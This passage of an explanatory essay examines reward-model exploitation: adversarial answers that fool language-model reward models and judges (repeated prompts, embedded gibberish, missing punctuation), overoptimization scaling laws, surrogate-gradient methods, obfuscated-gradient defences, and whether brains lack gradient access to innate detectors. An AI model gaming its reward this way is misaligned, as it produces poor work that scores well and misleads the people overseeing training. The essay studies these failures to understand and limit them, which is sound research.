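The first model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. These faults, like those in the image experiments, are easy to describe and don't depend on a precise arrangement of small details. The attacks rarely worked on a different reward model, so each model seems to have its own errors.

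Both policies had score-only access, and training the adversarial one took about as much computing time as an ordinary run. The large difference in success therefore came from their objectives. A score-only method could find the exploits, but a policy trained only to raise R₁ mostly produces good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM can't show how soon ordinary training would find the same exploits, because R₂ gives its policy a signal of where R₁ is likely to be wrong, which ordinary training lacks.

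The choice of judge mattered here, as it did for images. Attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model succeeded in 83% of cases when people judged them, but in only 24% when Llama 405B, a language model, did. Bukharin and colleagues think such judges may be fooled by the same answers that fool the reward model.

The attacks also helped repair reward models. After about 1,000 adversarial answers were added to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers, a policy could train for up to three times as many steps before its quality fell. After two rounds of this, Adv-RM could no longer find new exploits, but the process took three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding more examples made the results worse, possibly because the attacks on any one model are so similar.

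## Does withholding gradients stop exploitation or only delay it?

Language models are a good test case because developers have long trained them on scores alone, and researchers have measured where quality starts to fall. Training on scores alone doesn't rule out exploitation but might delay it, and how useful the delay is depends on what people do with the extra time.

### A peak reached on scores alone

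Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on about 90,000 of its labels. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They trained it without a KL penalty, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method whose clipping DDPO borrows.

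If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the onset of exploitation at

d* = e^(α/β − 1).

The constant α was about the same for every reward model, while β shrank as the reward model grew, so policies could train more against larger reward models before quality fell. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't exploit the reward model sooner. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

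The formula describes the data and doesn't come from a theory. It probably fails near the start, where it gives an infinite slope. The formula for keeping the best of n answers passed a harder test. Gao and colleagues chose it from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at 60,000.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on human preferences. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. These methods have no separate reward model whose gradient a developer could withhold, yet quality can still peak and then fall.

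Gao and colleagues also found that more training data made a reward model harder to exploit, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They ask how much a policy can truly improve if it may move at most K nats from the starting model and all the information about quality comes from M comparisons. In their model, the average gain is at most

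σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose that p is 0.01. With 300,000 comparisons, the size of their largest data set, the logarithm is about 8.7, so a policy gains nothing in this limit by moving further than 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would extend this to 11 nats and raise the limit on quality by only 12%.

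The proof covers any policy that learns from the comparisons, whatever the method. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons adds no information about quality, so access to its gradient can't raise the limit either. The proof uses a very simplified setting in which each answer's quality is an independent random draw, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Still, a formula of this shape closely fitted the results of Aouad and colleagues' experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people.

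### Learning the gradient from the scores

A learner with score-only access can also train a surrogate network to predict the scores, then follow the surrogate's gradient. As the policy changes, the learner submits new outputs, adds their scores to the training data and updates the surrogate. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) includes surrogates in its survey of ways to train image generators.

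The idea is older than these generators. In robot control, actor-critic methods train two networks: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the total reward that will follow an action. In a method called DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the actor's update is

E[(∂Q/∂a)(∂a/∂θ)],

where a is the action, θ the actor's parameters and Q the critic's prediction. This is the pathwise formula with the critic in place of the reward model. The environment supplies only rewards, and the critic turns them into a gradient.

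DDPG has its own exploitation problem, because the actor moves towards actions that the critic rates highly, and some of those ratings are high only because the critic is wrong. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The higher of the two ratings then averages 0.56. The critic learns partly from its own predictions about later actions, so the overestimate spreads. TD3, a successor to DDPG, trains two critics and has them learn from the lower of their two predictions, so an action looks better than it is only if both critics overrate it. If the two critics' errors are also independent of each other, the average in this example drops to −0.28.

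In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) used a surrogate to train image generators that need only two denoising steps. Policy-gradient methods struggle with these generators. The last step adds no noise, so DDPO's formula applies only to the first. Small changes to the intermediate image can also drastically change the final image, which makes gradient estimates very noisy.

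The method, LaSRO, starts with part of a pretrained diffusion model and trains it as a surrogate that predicts which of two latents the original reward model scores higher. This took about 12 hours on eight GPUs when the reward model was ImageReward. LaSRO then alternates between using the surrogate's gradient to improve the generator and updating the surrogate on newly scored pictures.

Although ImageReward has a gradient, LaSRO used only its scores. The generator's average score rose from 0.78 to 1.00, while a version of DDPO reached 0.83. Each figure comes from the point in training when the pictures were statistically closest to a set of reference images. Choosing that point is a rough guard against exploitation.

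Jia and colleagues report that the surrogate's gradient worked better than ImageReward's own. They think this is partly because LaSRO tolerates noise in the reward. A surrogate may also learn the broad trends in the scores and miss the narrow fluctuations, which would have much the same effect as smoothing. This is only one comparison, made by the group that designed the method, but it suggests that withholding a gradient doesn't always make a score harder to raise.

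Score-only training can produce a gradient as a by-product. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained a critic to predict a picture's final score from its partly denoised latent. During training, the critic only helped judge whether a run of denoising steps had gone better than expected. They then used its gradient to steer the generator as it made new pictures, which improved the results further. The critic learned from scores alone, so the same approach can supply a gradient for a reward that has none.

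Fitting a surrogate to scores can still take many queries. For the straight slope in 16,384 dimensions, a linear surrogate has 16,385 unknown numbers, and each reward query supplies one equation, so finding them all takes 16,385 queries without further assumptions. A surrogate saves queries by reusing old scores and by starting from a network already trained on many pictures. This prior training probably helps more with visible features than with arbitrary pixel patterns.

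### Which exploits carry over to the original?

A surrogate's prediction is the reward model's score plus the surrogate's own error, and following its gradient can raise either part. If only the error grows, the policy has exploited the surrogate alone. One new query to the reward model reveals this, and training the surrogate on the result helps to correct the error. A query doesn't reveal an exploit of the reward model itself, because the reward model scores the exploit highly. Regular updates therefore tend to remove the surrogate's own errors but not the reward model's.

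A surrogate can only learn the reward model's errors if they show up in the scores it trains on. If the reward model overrates attractive people, the scores of ordinary samples will reflect this, and the surrogate's gradient will point towards more of them. But a surrogate fitted to widely spaced points would miss the ripple from the earlier example and follow the straight slope underneath. Broad exploits should therefore transfer from a surrogate to the original more reliably than fine-grained ones.

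Experiments give mixed results on whether inputs that fool one network also fool another trained separately. The adversarial answers that Bukharin and colleagues found for one reward model rarely worked on another, but altered images that mislead one classifier often mislead a second. Transfer probably depends on how similar the networks and their training data are, and a surrogate has an advantage here because it learns from the original reward model's scores.

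### What useless gradients did for image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against adversarial attacks on image classifiers. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, for example with a step that has no derivative, with randomness or with a very long chain of calculations. The researchers approximated the missing derivatives, averaged over the randomness and reformulated the long chains. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, which showed that the defences had made misleading images harder to find but had not eliminated them.

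Adversarial training, which adds misleading images to the training data with their correct labels, held up better. One classifier trained this way still got 47% of the attacked images right, while six of the seven others fell to 9% or less. This defence changes how the classifier responds to misleading images, so it doesn't depend on hiding them from an attacker.

The lesson applies only partly to reward models. An attacker who fails can switch to another method, whereas PPO keeps using the same one until a developer changes it. Attackers can also set every pixel directly, which a generator's parameters may not allow. The 2018 results are therefore good evidence that exploits remain when the gradient is withheld, but weaker evidence that an ordinary score-only run will find them.

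A more recent claim concerns classifiers that themselves learn by reinforcement. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained a classifier to guess labels and rewarded it for each correct guess. Here the reinforcement learning shapes the network under attack and not the system that attacks it. They compared it with an ordinary supervised classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories:

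| Source of the altered images | Supervised classifier, correct | Reinforcement-trained classifier, correct |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, a standard gradient attack | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| APGD-CE, a stronger gradient attack | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square, an attack that uses no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD against the supervised classifier only | 5.8% | 8.3% |

(The attacks had different limits on how much they could change an image, so only the two classifiers in each row are comparable.)

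The large advantage under PGD nearly disappears under the other attacks. The reinforcement-trained classifier got 49% of images right when Zou and colleagues used PGD to make them against that classifier, but only 8% when they made them against the supervised one. Full access should make an attack stronger, and Athalye and colleagues treat the opposite result as a warning sign that the gradients are useless. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, caution that such signs aren't conclusive, because some defences of this kind don't show them. The successful attacks are more direct evidence here. Zou's group agrees that the training makes misleading images harder to find but doesn't remove them.

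The classifier trained with both reinforcement learning and adversarial training got 32% right under the Square attack, compared with 20% for supervised adversarial training. Square doesn't use gradients, so the improvement can't be due only to gradients being useless to the attacker. But reinforcement learning made 20 times as many passes through the training data, so longer adversarial training may explain some of the difference.

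### When a delay is worth having

If the exploits remain, slowing the policy down can still help, as long as training ends before the policy reaches them. The KL penalty raises the same issue. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it made the gold score level off earlier, but the score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Liang and colleagues similarly found that the penalty slowed the rise in reward for image generators, but that the pictures had similar faults at comparable rewards. Lambert thinks a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimization at a given distance, though training may take longer. Gao and colleagues say their result could depend on the settings they chose.

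Score-only training doesn't guarantee a long delay either. When Liang and colleagues rewarded their generator only for correct objects and arrangement, it began to leave out backgrounds. They report that such faults can appear very early. Adding a human-preference reward postponed these faults but didn't prevent them, so the group still recommends early stopping.

An example with invented numbers shows when a delay matters. Suppose that two runs follow Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve, and that d, the square root of the KL divergence, grows in proportion to the number of reward queries. (In their experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.) The run that uses gradients reaches the onset of exploitation after 2,000 queries. The run that uses only scores needs 200 times as many, or 400,000. A person who inspects each run after 100,000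 queries sees the first after its onset and the second before it.

If x is the distance travelled as a fraction of the distance at onset, the quality gained, as a fraction of its peak, is

x(1 − log x),

whatever the values of α and β. This falls to zero at x = e, or about 2.7. After that the policy is worse than the starting model.

| Invented example | With gradients | Scores only |
|---|---|---|
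| Onset of exploitation | 2,000 queries | 400,000 queries |
| Worse than the starting model | After about 5,400 | After about 1,090,000 |
| State at the inspection | Long past the onset | 60% of the possible gain, no fall in quality |

If training stops at the inspection, the delay has prevented exploitation. But the developer could have gotten the same 60% gain by stopping the gradient run after 500 queries.

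People may not be able to inspect a fast run often enough. If they inspect every 1,000 queries, they get only three inspections of the gradient run between the onset of exploitation and the point where the policy becomes worse than the starting model, compared with almost 700 of the score-only run. The extra inspections are useful as long as the inspectors can recognise the fault.

A delay can also make a single inspection misleading. The score-only run looks fine after 100,000 queries. If the developer takes this as proof that the reward model is safe and continues training to 1.2 million queries without checking again, the final policy will be worse than the starting one. With gradient access, the first inspection would have revealed the problem.

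People can also use the extra time to collect fresh judgements and replace the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into k equal rounds would move the onset k times as far from the starting model, assuming that each replacement has the same α and β and that the distances covered between replacements add together. They expect this to break down if the rounds become too short.

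When queries are expensive, withholding gradients can stop exploitation instead of only delaying it. If each query in the example were a laboratory test costing $1, a budget of $100,000 would run out before the score-only run reached its onset. When queries cost almost nothing, computing time matters more. At the time ratio of about 1.4 from the largest comparison on image generators, the onset in the example would move only from 2,000 to 2,800, still long before the inspection.

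The delay also depends on how well the score-only learner uses its scores. If a surrogate reduced the slowdown from 200-fold to 20-fold, exploitation would begin after 40,000 queries, well before anyone checked for it.

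## Do brains lack gradient access to their innate detectors?

Brains may train their own surrogates of their innate detectors. Before treating animals as an example of learning without gradients, we therefore need to know which parts of the brain learn, which act as fixed detectors, and what signals pass between them.

### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two parts in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. He argues that it learns from scratch, meaning its outputs are useless to the animal at first and improve only with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits come largely ready-made from the genome. It runs reflexes and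 sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem each do their own sensory processing. For vision, the learning subsystem has the visual cortex, and the steering subsystem has the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird, and a brainstem circuit links such shapes directly to running away. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error could be killed before it learned. The circuit is an innate detector with its own visual input, much as a frozen reward model has its own layers for processing an image.

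The visual cortex can recognise far more than the colliculus, but the genome can't connect a reflex to it in the same way. If the cortex learns from scratch, some of its neurons may represent expanding dark shapes, but which ones depends on the animal's experience. Nerve fibres from the retina, however, arrive in predictable places. The genome can therefore build a detector for a pattern of light or a taste, but not for debt or popularity. People blind from birth care about others too, even though their cortex develops a very different layout and a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept "person" would probably connect to the wrong neurons.

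This argument has gaps. Some functions, such as responding to faces, settle in roughly the same patch of cortex in most people, and a rough location might be enough for a crude detector. The argument also limits only what the detectors can take as input, and doesn't show that a learner can't obtain their derivatives.

Some of this picture is standard neuroscience, such as the roles of the colliculus in vision and the hypothalamus in hunger and thirst, but the overall division is Byrnes's synthesis. The review *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) supports it with atlases of the mouse brain, which show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has many more neurons but mostly repeats the same types. This makes sense if the deep regions hold many separate rules and the cortex runs a general learning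 method. But the paper has not passed peer review, and Byrnes inspired its framework and helped with the writing, so it isn't an independent test of his idea.

The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is more contested. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes counts many neural network modellers among its supporters. Its opponents include evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, who think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. If they are right, some innate detectors may be among the learning circuits, and a derivative would have a shorter distance to travel between them.

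### The path a derivative would have to take

Let θ be the strengths of the learner's synapses, a its commands to the muscles, s the resulting signals from the senses and r the detector's output. By the chain rule, a small change in θ changes r at the rate

dr/dθ = (∂r/∂s)(∂s/∂a)(∂a/∂θ).

The factor ∂r/∂s is the derivative through the detector and corresponds to a reward model's gradient. The factor ∂s/∂a describes how muscle commands change the senses through the body and the outside world, and ∂a/∂θ lies inside the learner. For an image generator, ∂s/∂a is trivial because the generator's output is the reward model's input.

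Debates about whether brains use backpropagation are mostly about ∂a/∂θ. A brain could compute that factor perfectly and still lack access to the gradient of its innate detectors.

### Back through the detector

Backpropagation sends derivatives backwards along every connection and multiplies them by the connection's strength. Chemical synapses carry signals in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections running the other way with matching strengths. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Many have thought backpropagation incompatible with biology since Francis Crick published a sceptical paper in 1989. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* disputes this and cites several long-standing proposals for how neurons could implement backpropagation.

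One proposal, feedback alignment, uses backward connections with random, fixed strengths. This can train a network because the forward connections gradually adjust until the random feedback becomes useful. In other proposals, feedback slightly changes the activity of earlier neurons, and each neuron learns from the size of that change. Either process could plausibly occur in the cortex, since its areas mostly connect in both directions.

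Neither idea works so easily for an innate detector. Feedback alignment requires the forward connections to learn, but a frozen detector's forward connections are fixed. The backward connections would have to learn to match the forward ones, or the genome would have to specify both sets so that they match. Feedback that changes a neuron's activity is a derivative only if the change reflects how much that neuron affects the detector's output. Standard accounts of the superior colliculus include no such signal.

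A detector that doesn't learn by gradient descent also has little need for its own derivatives. The steering subsystem does change during life, and Chen and Macosko mention puberty, body fat and social dominance as triggers. But they compare these changes to updating variables in a program rather than adjusting a network's weights. Innate detectors are therefore only roughly frozen, but the way they change gives no reason to expect a backward path for gradients through them.

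### Through muscles and the outside world

The outside world has no backward pass either. When a mouse turns its head, new light reaches its retina, but the mouse receives no signal showing how much each muscle contributed to each change. It has to estimate this from experience.

In *Integrating Reward- and Error-Based Learning via Action Gradients*, Garibbo, Aitchison and Costa propose that the cerebellum makes this estimate. In their model, the cerebellum predicts how much a change in a movement will change the sensory outcome, and learns by comparing those predictions with what happens from one attempt to the next. Other brain areas estimate how the outcome needs to change. Multiplying the two estimates gives a gradient for the movement.

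Suppose a person reaches for a target and lands 3 cm too far to the right. The squared error is 9, and its slope is 6 per centimetre. If the cerebellum has learned that turning the arm by one degree moves the hand 0.5 cm, the slope is 3 per degree, and the person should aim further left. Someone who can't see the hand and learns only whether it hit the target has to rely on reward. The model then uses

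δ(a − μ),

where μ is the average movement, a is the movement on this attempt and δ is how much the reward exceeded expectations. If a random turn of one degree to the left brings 0.5 more reward than expected, the average shifts to the left in proportion to 0.5. This is a policy-gradient update.

The model combines the two gradients. Weights of 0.4 for the sensory gradient and 0.6 for the reward-based one best matched an experiment in which people had both kinds of feedback. The model also reproduced how variable people's movements were with each kind of feedback. This fit to behaviour doesn't show that the cerebellum computes a derivative.

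The reaching task also makes ∂r/∂s easy to find, because a person who sees both hand and target can see which way to correct. An innate detector usually provides no visible target. Garibbo and colleagues accept that a learner given only a success or failure signal is left with the reward-based gradient. Their model makes it plausible that brains learn the effects of their own movements, but it doesn't explain how the learner would obtain an innate detector's derivative.

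### One number or many

The best-known reward signal in the brain is the neurotransmitter dopamine. In experiments that Byrnes reviews in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Wolfram Schultz gave monkeys juice after a flash of light. At first, their dopamine neurons fired in a burst when unexpected juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the pattern, the burst came at the flash instead, and activity dipped if the juice didn't follow. This resembles the reward prediction error in reinforcement learning:

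δ = reward now + value now − previous value,

where value means the expected total of future rewards. If dopamine carried only this number, the learner would clearly have score-only access.

But dopamine neurons don't all behave alike, and some even fire during unpleasant experiences. According to an Asterisk magazine article on Byrnes's theory, fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different compartment of the mushroom body, a centre for learned associations.

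Similar variety appears in mice. While a mouse runs through a virtual maze and decides where to turn, some of its dopamine neurons respond to its position and others to its speed or to visual cues. When the reward arrives, they respond much more uniformly. This may be because each neuron receives a different part of the brain's value estimate. If value is the sum of one part based on position and another based on visual cues, one neuron could signal errors in the first part and another errors in the second, while both respond to the same reward. The variety would then come from the learner's own predictions, and the reward would still arrive as a single score.

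Some models treat dopamine as a true gradient, with a different error signal for each part of the striatum. This would make learning much more efficient. But for the signal to contain the gradient of an innate reward, some circuit would first have to calculate how that reward depends on the animal's movements. These models don't show how a brain could do that for a fixed visual detector.

Having many signals also differs from having a gradient. Twenty detectors with one output each provide 20 scores, while the derivative of one visual detector with respect to the roughly one million nerve fibres leaving a human eye would contain about a million numbers. Separate signals for sweetness and warmth help an animal tell more easily what caused each, but it still has to learn from experience how each score depends on its actions.

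Some dopamine signals may be gradients of prediction error. Byrnes suggests that one circuit in the amygdala learns when to flinch from a signal that indicates whether it should have fired. If the circuit's output is p and the correct output is y, the squared error ½(p − y)² has the derivative p − y, so a single number is the entire gradient with respect to that output. *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies* extends this to 47 signals that train 47 outputs. But the gradient of a prediction error doesn't indicate how to change the world to make the detector respond more. Byrnes has since warned that his earlier dopamine post contains important errors, mostly about anatomy, though he still defends the general picture.

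### Learning to predict the detectors

Circuits that learn to predict the detectors are the main complication for the claim that brains have only scores. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 6. Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of "thought assessors", each of which predicts one signal from the steering subsystem. He describes a repeating process:

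1. The cortex produces a thought, such as a plan to eat candy.

2. The assessors use the activity behind that thought to predict, for example, a sweet taste.

3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with information from its own senses and from the body, and produces an overall rating of the thought, called its valence.

4. A thought with high valence persists and can lead to action, while one with low valence gives way to another.

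5. The steering subsystem's later signals train the assessors to make better predictions.

Fear of spiders could be an example of such learning. Byrnes suggests in *Inner alignment in the brain*, an earlier account whose details he has since revised, that the colliculus detects a dark, scuttling shape and triggers a flinch and a faster heartbeat. The cortex receives the sight of the spider and the bodily reaction, and learns to associate them. Later, just imagining a spider can make the heart race. Exposure therapy can weaken the reaction, though Byrnes is unsure whether it changes the detector itself or only what the cortex has learned.

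There is little direct evidence for thought assessors. Byrnes presents them as his own belief rather than a consensus, and a largely sympathetic article in Asterisk calls his theory "far from validated in its details". The more general idea that brains learn to predict rewards has much better support, and it is enough to raise the problem.

A thought assessor would be a surrogate for part of the steering subsystem. In the simplest case, its prediction is a weighted sum, p = Σwᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the activity of the i-th cortical neuron and wᵢ is the strength of that neuron's connection to the assessor. The derivative of the prediction with respect to zᵢ is wᵢ. If a neuron active during thoughts of honey has a weight of 0.8, thinking about honey more strongly raises the predicted reward.

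The brain already stores this derivative in its synapses, but may not be able to use it to train the cortex. Byrnes places most of the assessors in the striatum, where the cortical neurons' output fibres end, so the weights there would have to affect learning back in the cortex. This is the same weight transport problem as in the colliculus, but it is less severe because both the assessors and the cortex can learn, and circuits through the striatum loop back to the cortex. It is unknown whether these loops carry anything like a derivative.

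Byrnes's account doesn't require a gradient. He compares the choice of thoughts with the way some bacteria swim. A bacterium moves in a straight line and occasionally turns in a random direction, but turns less often while conditions are improving. It ends up moving towards better conditions without calculating which direction is best. Brains could search through thoughts in a similar way, with much better ways of generating the next thought. Recordings from rats at a fork in a maze suggest that the rats imagine each path in turn before choosing.

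An animal can imagine many plans for every one it tries, so this kind of search gets more out of each real reward. It can also go wrong without derivatives. In the robot experiments, planners that used only scores found plans that worked only in the world model. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, Byrnes suggests that brains extend short-term predictions by connecting predictors in a loop with the steering subsystem. If a predictor learns partly from its own later output, its mistakes could spread, as they do in the critics used in robot control.

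Even a perfect gradient through an assessor would be of limited use for finding a detector's narrow errors, because the assessor's inputs are patterns the cortex has learned rather than individual receptors in the eye. The gradient could make an animal more likely to think about honey and then look for some, but it couldn't identify the exact pattern of light that would most excite a visual detector.

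The assessors do give the learner another way to affect its rewards. Their predictions are inputs to the steering subsystem, so a thought can trigger an innate response without anything happening outside the head. Byrnes's example is imagining kittens shivering in the rain in order to cry. The steering subsystem doesn't always follow the learned prediction of valence, though. If an animal urgently needs salt, expecting a salty taste can make a plan attractive even though the animal found that taste unpleasant in the past.

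No established pathway gives the brain the derivative of an innate detector with respect to the detector's sensory input, so the claim that brains lack gradient access holds up well for that derivative. But brains probably have more than scores to work with. They may learn approximate gradients for their movements and for the detectors' responses, and they can search their own predictions even if they never compute a derivative.

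### Safeguard or by-product?

Byrnes explains the separate detectors by what the genome can and can't wire. He doesn't argue in these posts that brains evolved without access to the detectors' derivatives as a protection against exploitation, and neither do Garibbo and colleagues or the Asterisk article. Chen and Macosko come closest to a safeguard argument when they describe the brain's many opposing drives as a system of "checks-and-balances". Hunger may pull an animal towards food while fear keeps it from entering a dangerous place to get it. Opposing drives could limit the harm from exploiting one of them, whether or not the brain has gradient access to its detectors.

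The lack of gradient access is more likely a by-product than an evolved safeguard. Animals would lack these derivatives even if exploitation had never harmed their ancestors, because synapses are one-way and there is no backward pass through the outside world. For the lack to be an evolved safeguard, some animals would have needed at least a partial backward pathway and left fewer descendants because they used it to exploit their detectors. Such a pathway could also have helped them learn to find food faster. If it never evolved because the extra neurons required too many resources, any protection would still be accidental.

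Evolution can change what feedback a learner receives, so a safeguard is possible. As Asterisk describes, young songbirds practise by comparing their notes with a memory of an adult's song, and dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to it or further away. When a bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals, which keeps the learned song stable. This protects a learned skill from change rather than a detector from exploitation. Stronger evidence for a safeguard would be a species that still has a working backward pathway from an innate detector but blocks it when the learner could use it to trigger false rewards.

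## Is the missing gradient what protects biological detectors?

The lack of gradient access could still protect animals, even if it didn't evolve for that purpose. But if it protected them strongly, exploits of innate detectors would be rare, since no animal is known to have access to these gradients. Biologists have known of such exploits since the 1940s, and some took very little searching to find.

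### Gulls, cuckoos and saccharin

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. When a newly hatched chick pecks at the bill, the parent brings up food. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks models of gull heads and counted their pecks. He and Albert Perdeck described the work in *On the Stimulus Situation Releasing the Begging Response in the Newly Hatched Herring Gull Chick* (1950). They varied features such as the colour of the spot and the shape of the bill, then combined the ones that worked best. A thin red rod with three white bands near its tip drew about a quarter more pecks than a lifelike head.

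Biologists call this a supernormal stimulus, an artificial cue that triggers a stronger response than the natural one. The rod is an exploit if we take food as the held-out judge, because it gets more pecks than a parent's bill but never feeds the chick. Tinbergen had only the peck counts to guide him, so he was doing a score-only search by hand.

The most famous result of this work, the preference for red spots, needed a correction. Carel ten Cate (2009), in *Niko Tinbergen and the Red Patch on the Herring Gull's Beak*, went back to the first reports and found that a black spot had originally drawn more pecks than a red one. Tinbergen blamed his method, since he had shown the chicks the red-spotted model far more often than the others and they may have got used to it. He ran a small extra test, rescaled the numbers and later published them without explaining where they came from. When ten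 Cate and his colleagues repeated the experiment with a better design, the chicks did prefer red. This correction doesn't affect the rod result. In the 1960s Jack Hailman found that chicks of a related species, the laughing gull, aim better and become choosier with experience, so the response isn't completely fixed at hatching.

Evolution did the searching in the case of the common cuckoo. A cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and the cuckoo chick pushes out the host's eggs and young. The hosts then feed it for weeks, even as it grows to several times their size. *Signals of Need in Parent–Offspring Communication and Their Exploitation by the Common Cuckoo* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) found that reed warblers adjust how much food they bring according to the total area of open mouths they see and the rate of begging calls they hear. A single cuckoo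 chick shows less open mouth than a brood of warblers, but it makes up for this by calling as fast as a whole brood.

Cuckoos whose calls brought more food left more descendants. Evolution worked from this feedback alone, without gradients through the warbler's brain, but over an enormous number of trials.

In both of these cases somebody other than the animal found the exploit, whereas a policy in training has to find it for itself. Rats that learn to seek out saccharin are a closer match. Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no usable energy. *Reward Value of a Non-Nutritive Sweet Taste* (Sheffield and Roby, 1950) found that hungry rats would learn new behaviour to get it. The rats' taste detectors gave saccharin a high score, and the rats learned from that score alone. However, a chemist had discovered its taste by accident in 1879, and a person still had to put it within the rats' reach.

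These exploits are all easy to describe: more red, more contrast, faster calls, and sweetness without sugar. They resemble the exaggerated colour that image generators produced both with and without gradients.

### Images evolved from firing rates

Neuroscientists have since automated Tinbergen's kind of search and aimed it at single neurons. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, let the firing of neurons in a monkey's brain decide which images to try next:

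1. An image generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into a picture. The generator had learned from more than a million photographs.

2. The search starts with 40 codes that produce random grey textures. The monkey sees each picture for a tenth of a second while an electrode records how strongly the neuron fires.

3. The ten codes with the strongest responses survive unchanged. The algorithm makes 30 new ones by mixing pairs of codes, favouring those with strong responses, and randomly changing some of their numbers.

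4. This repeats for up to 250 generations, which takes one to three hours.

Most of these experiments were in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to complex shapes such as faces. The neurons' responses to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, and almost always rose. The strongest responses to synthetic and reference images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the response to the synthetic images was stronger in 24 of these. At one site, photographs of a familiar animal carer in a mask and gown evoked slightly stronger responses than any image the search had produced.

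One neuron's images evolved into a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Separate runs on different days produced similar pictures. Out of 2,550 natural images, the neuron responded most strongly to those of monkeys' bodies and faces. So the search seems to have found and exaggerated a real preference, much as Tinbergen's rod did.

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used gradients instead, working in V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* explains the general procedure. Researchers first train a network to predict how recorded neurons respond to natural images. They then use the network as a surrogate for the neurons to design images that should excite them as much as possible, and show these images to the animal.

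| | Ponce and colleagues | Bashivan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Six macaques | Three macaques |
| Area | IT | V4 |
| Size | 46 experiments | About 100 recording sites |
| Search | Genetic algorithm using firing rates | Gradient through a network model |
| Comparison | Sets of 108 or 2,550 reference images | 640 naturalistic images |
| Result | Synthetic images stronger in 24 experiments, weaker in 1, no clear difference in 21 | Typically about 40% above the strongest response to the comparison images |

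The two results aren't directly comparable, because the areas and the comparison images differ. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the V4 recordings, describes the 640 images as grey pictures of computer-rendered objects on random natural backgrounds. It is easier to exceed the best response to these images than the best response to everything a monkey might see.

Ponce and colleagues also compared the two kinds of search directly, at two sites in one monkey. They evolved images for each site while recording its responses to natural images. They then fitted a network model to the natural-image responses and followed the model's gradient to design a second set of images. They showed the monkey each image from both sets at least 25 times. The evolved images excited the neurons significantly more than the gradient-designed ones.

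This result is compatible with the theory that gradients speed up the search, because the search used the model's gradient, not the neuron's. The model overestimated the neurons' responses to its own images and underestimated their responses to the evolved images, so the gradient search had partly exploited the model. Shifting the image slightly at random during the search, a form of smoothing, made the model's images work better.

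The gradient method might have done better if Ponce's group had kept updating the model with the neurons' responses to the method's images. Their comparison was also small, and the winning method was their own. Even a much larger comparison couldn't test gradient access to the neuron itself, because nobody has that access.

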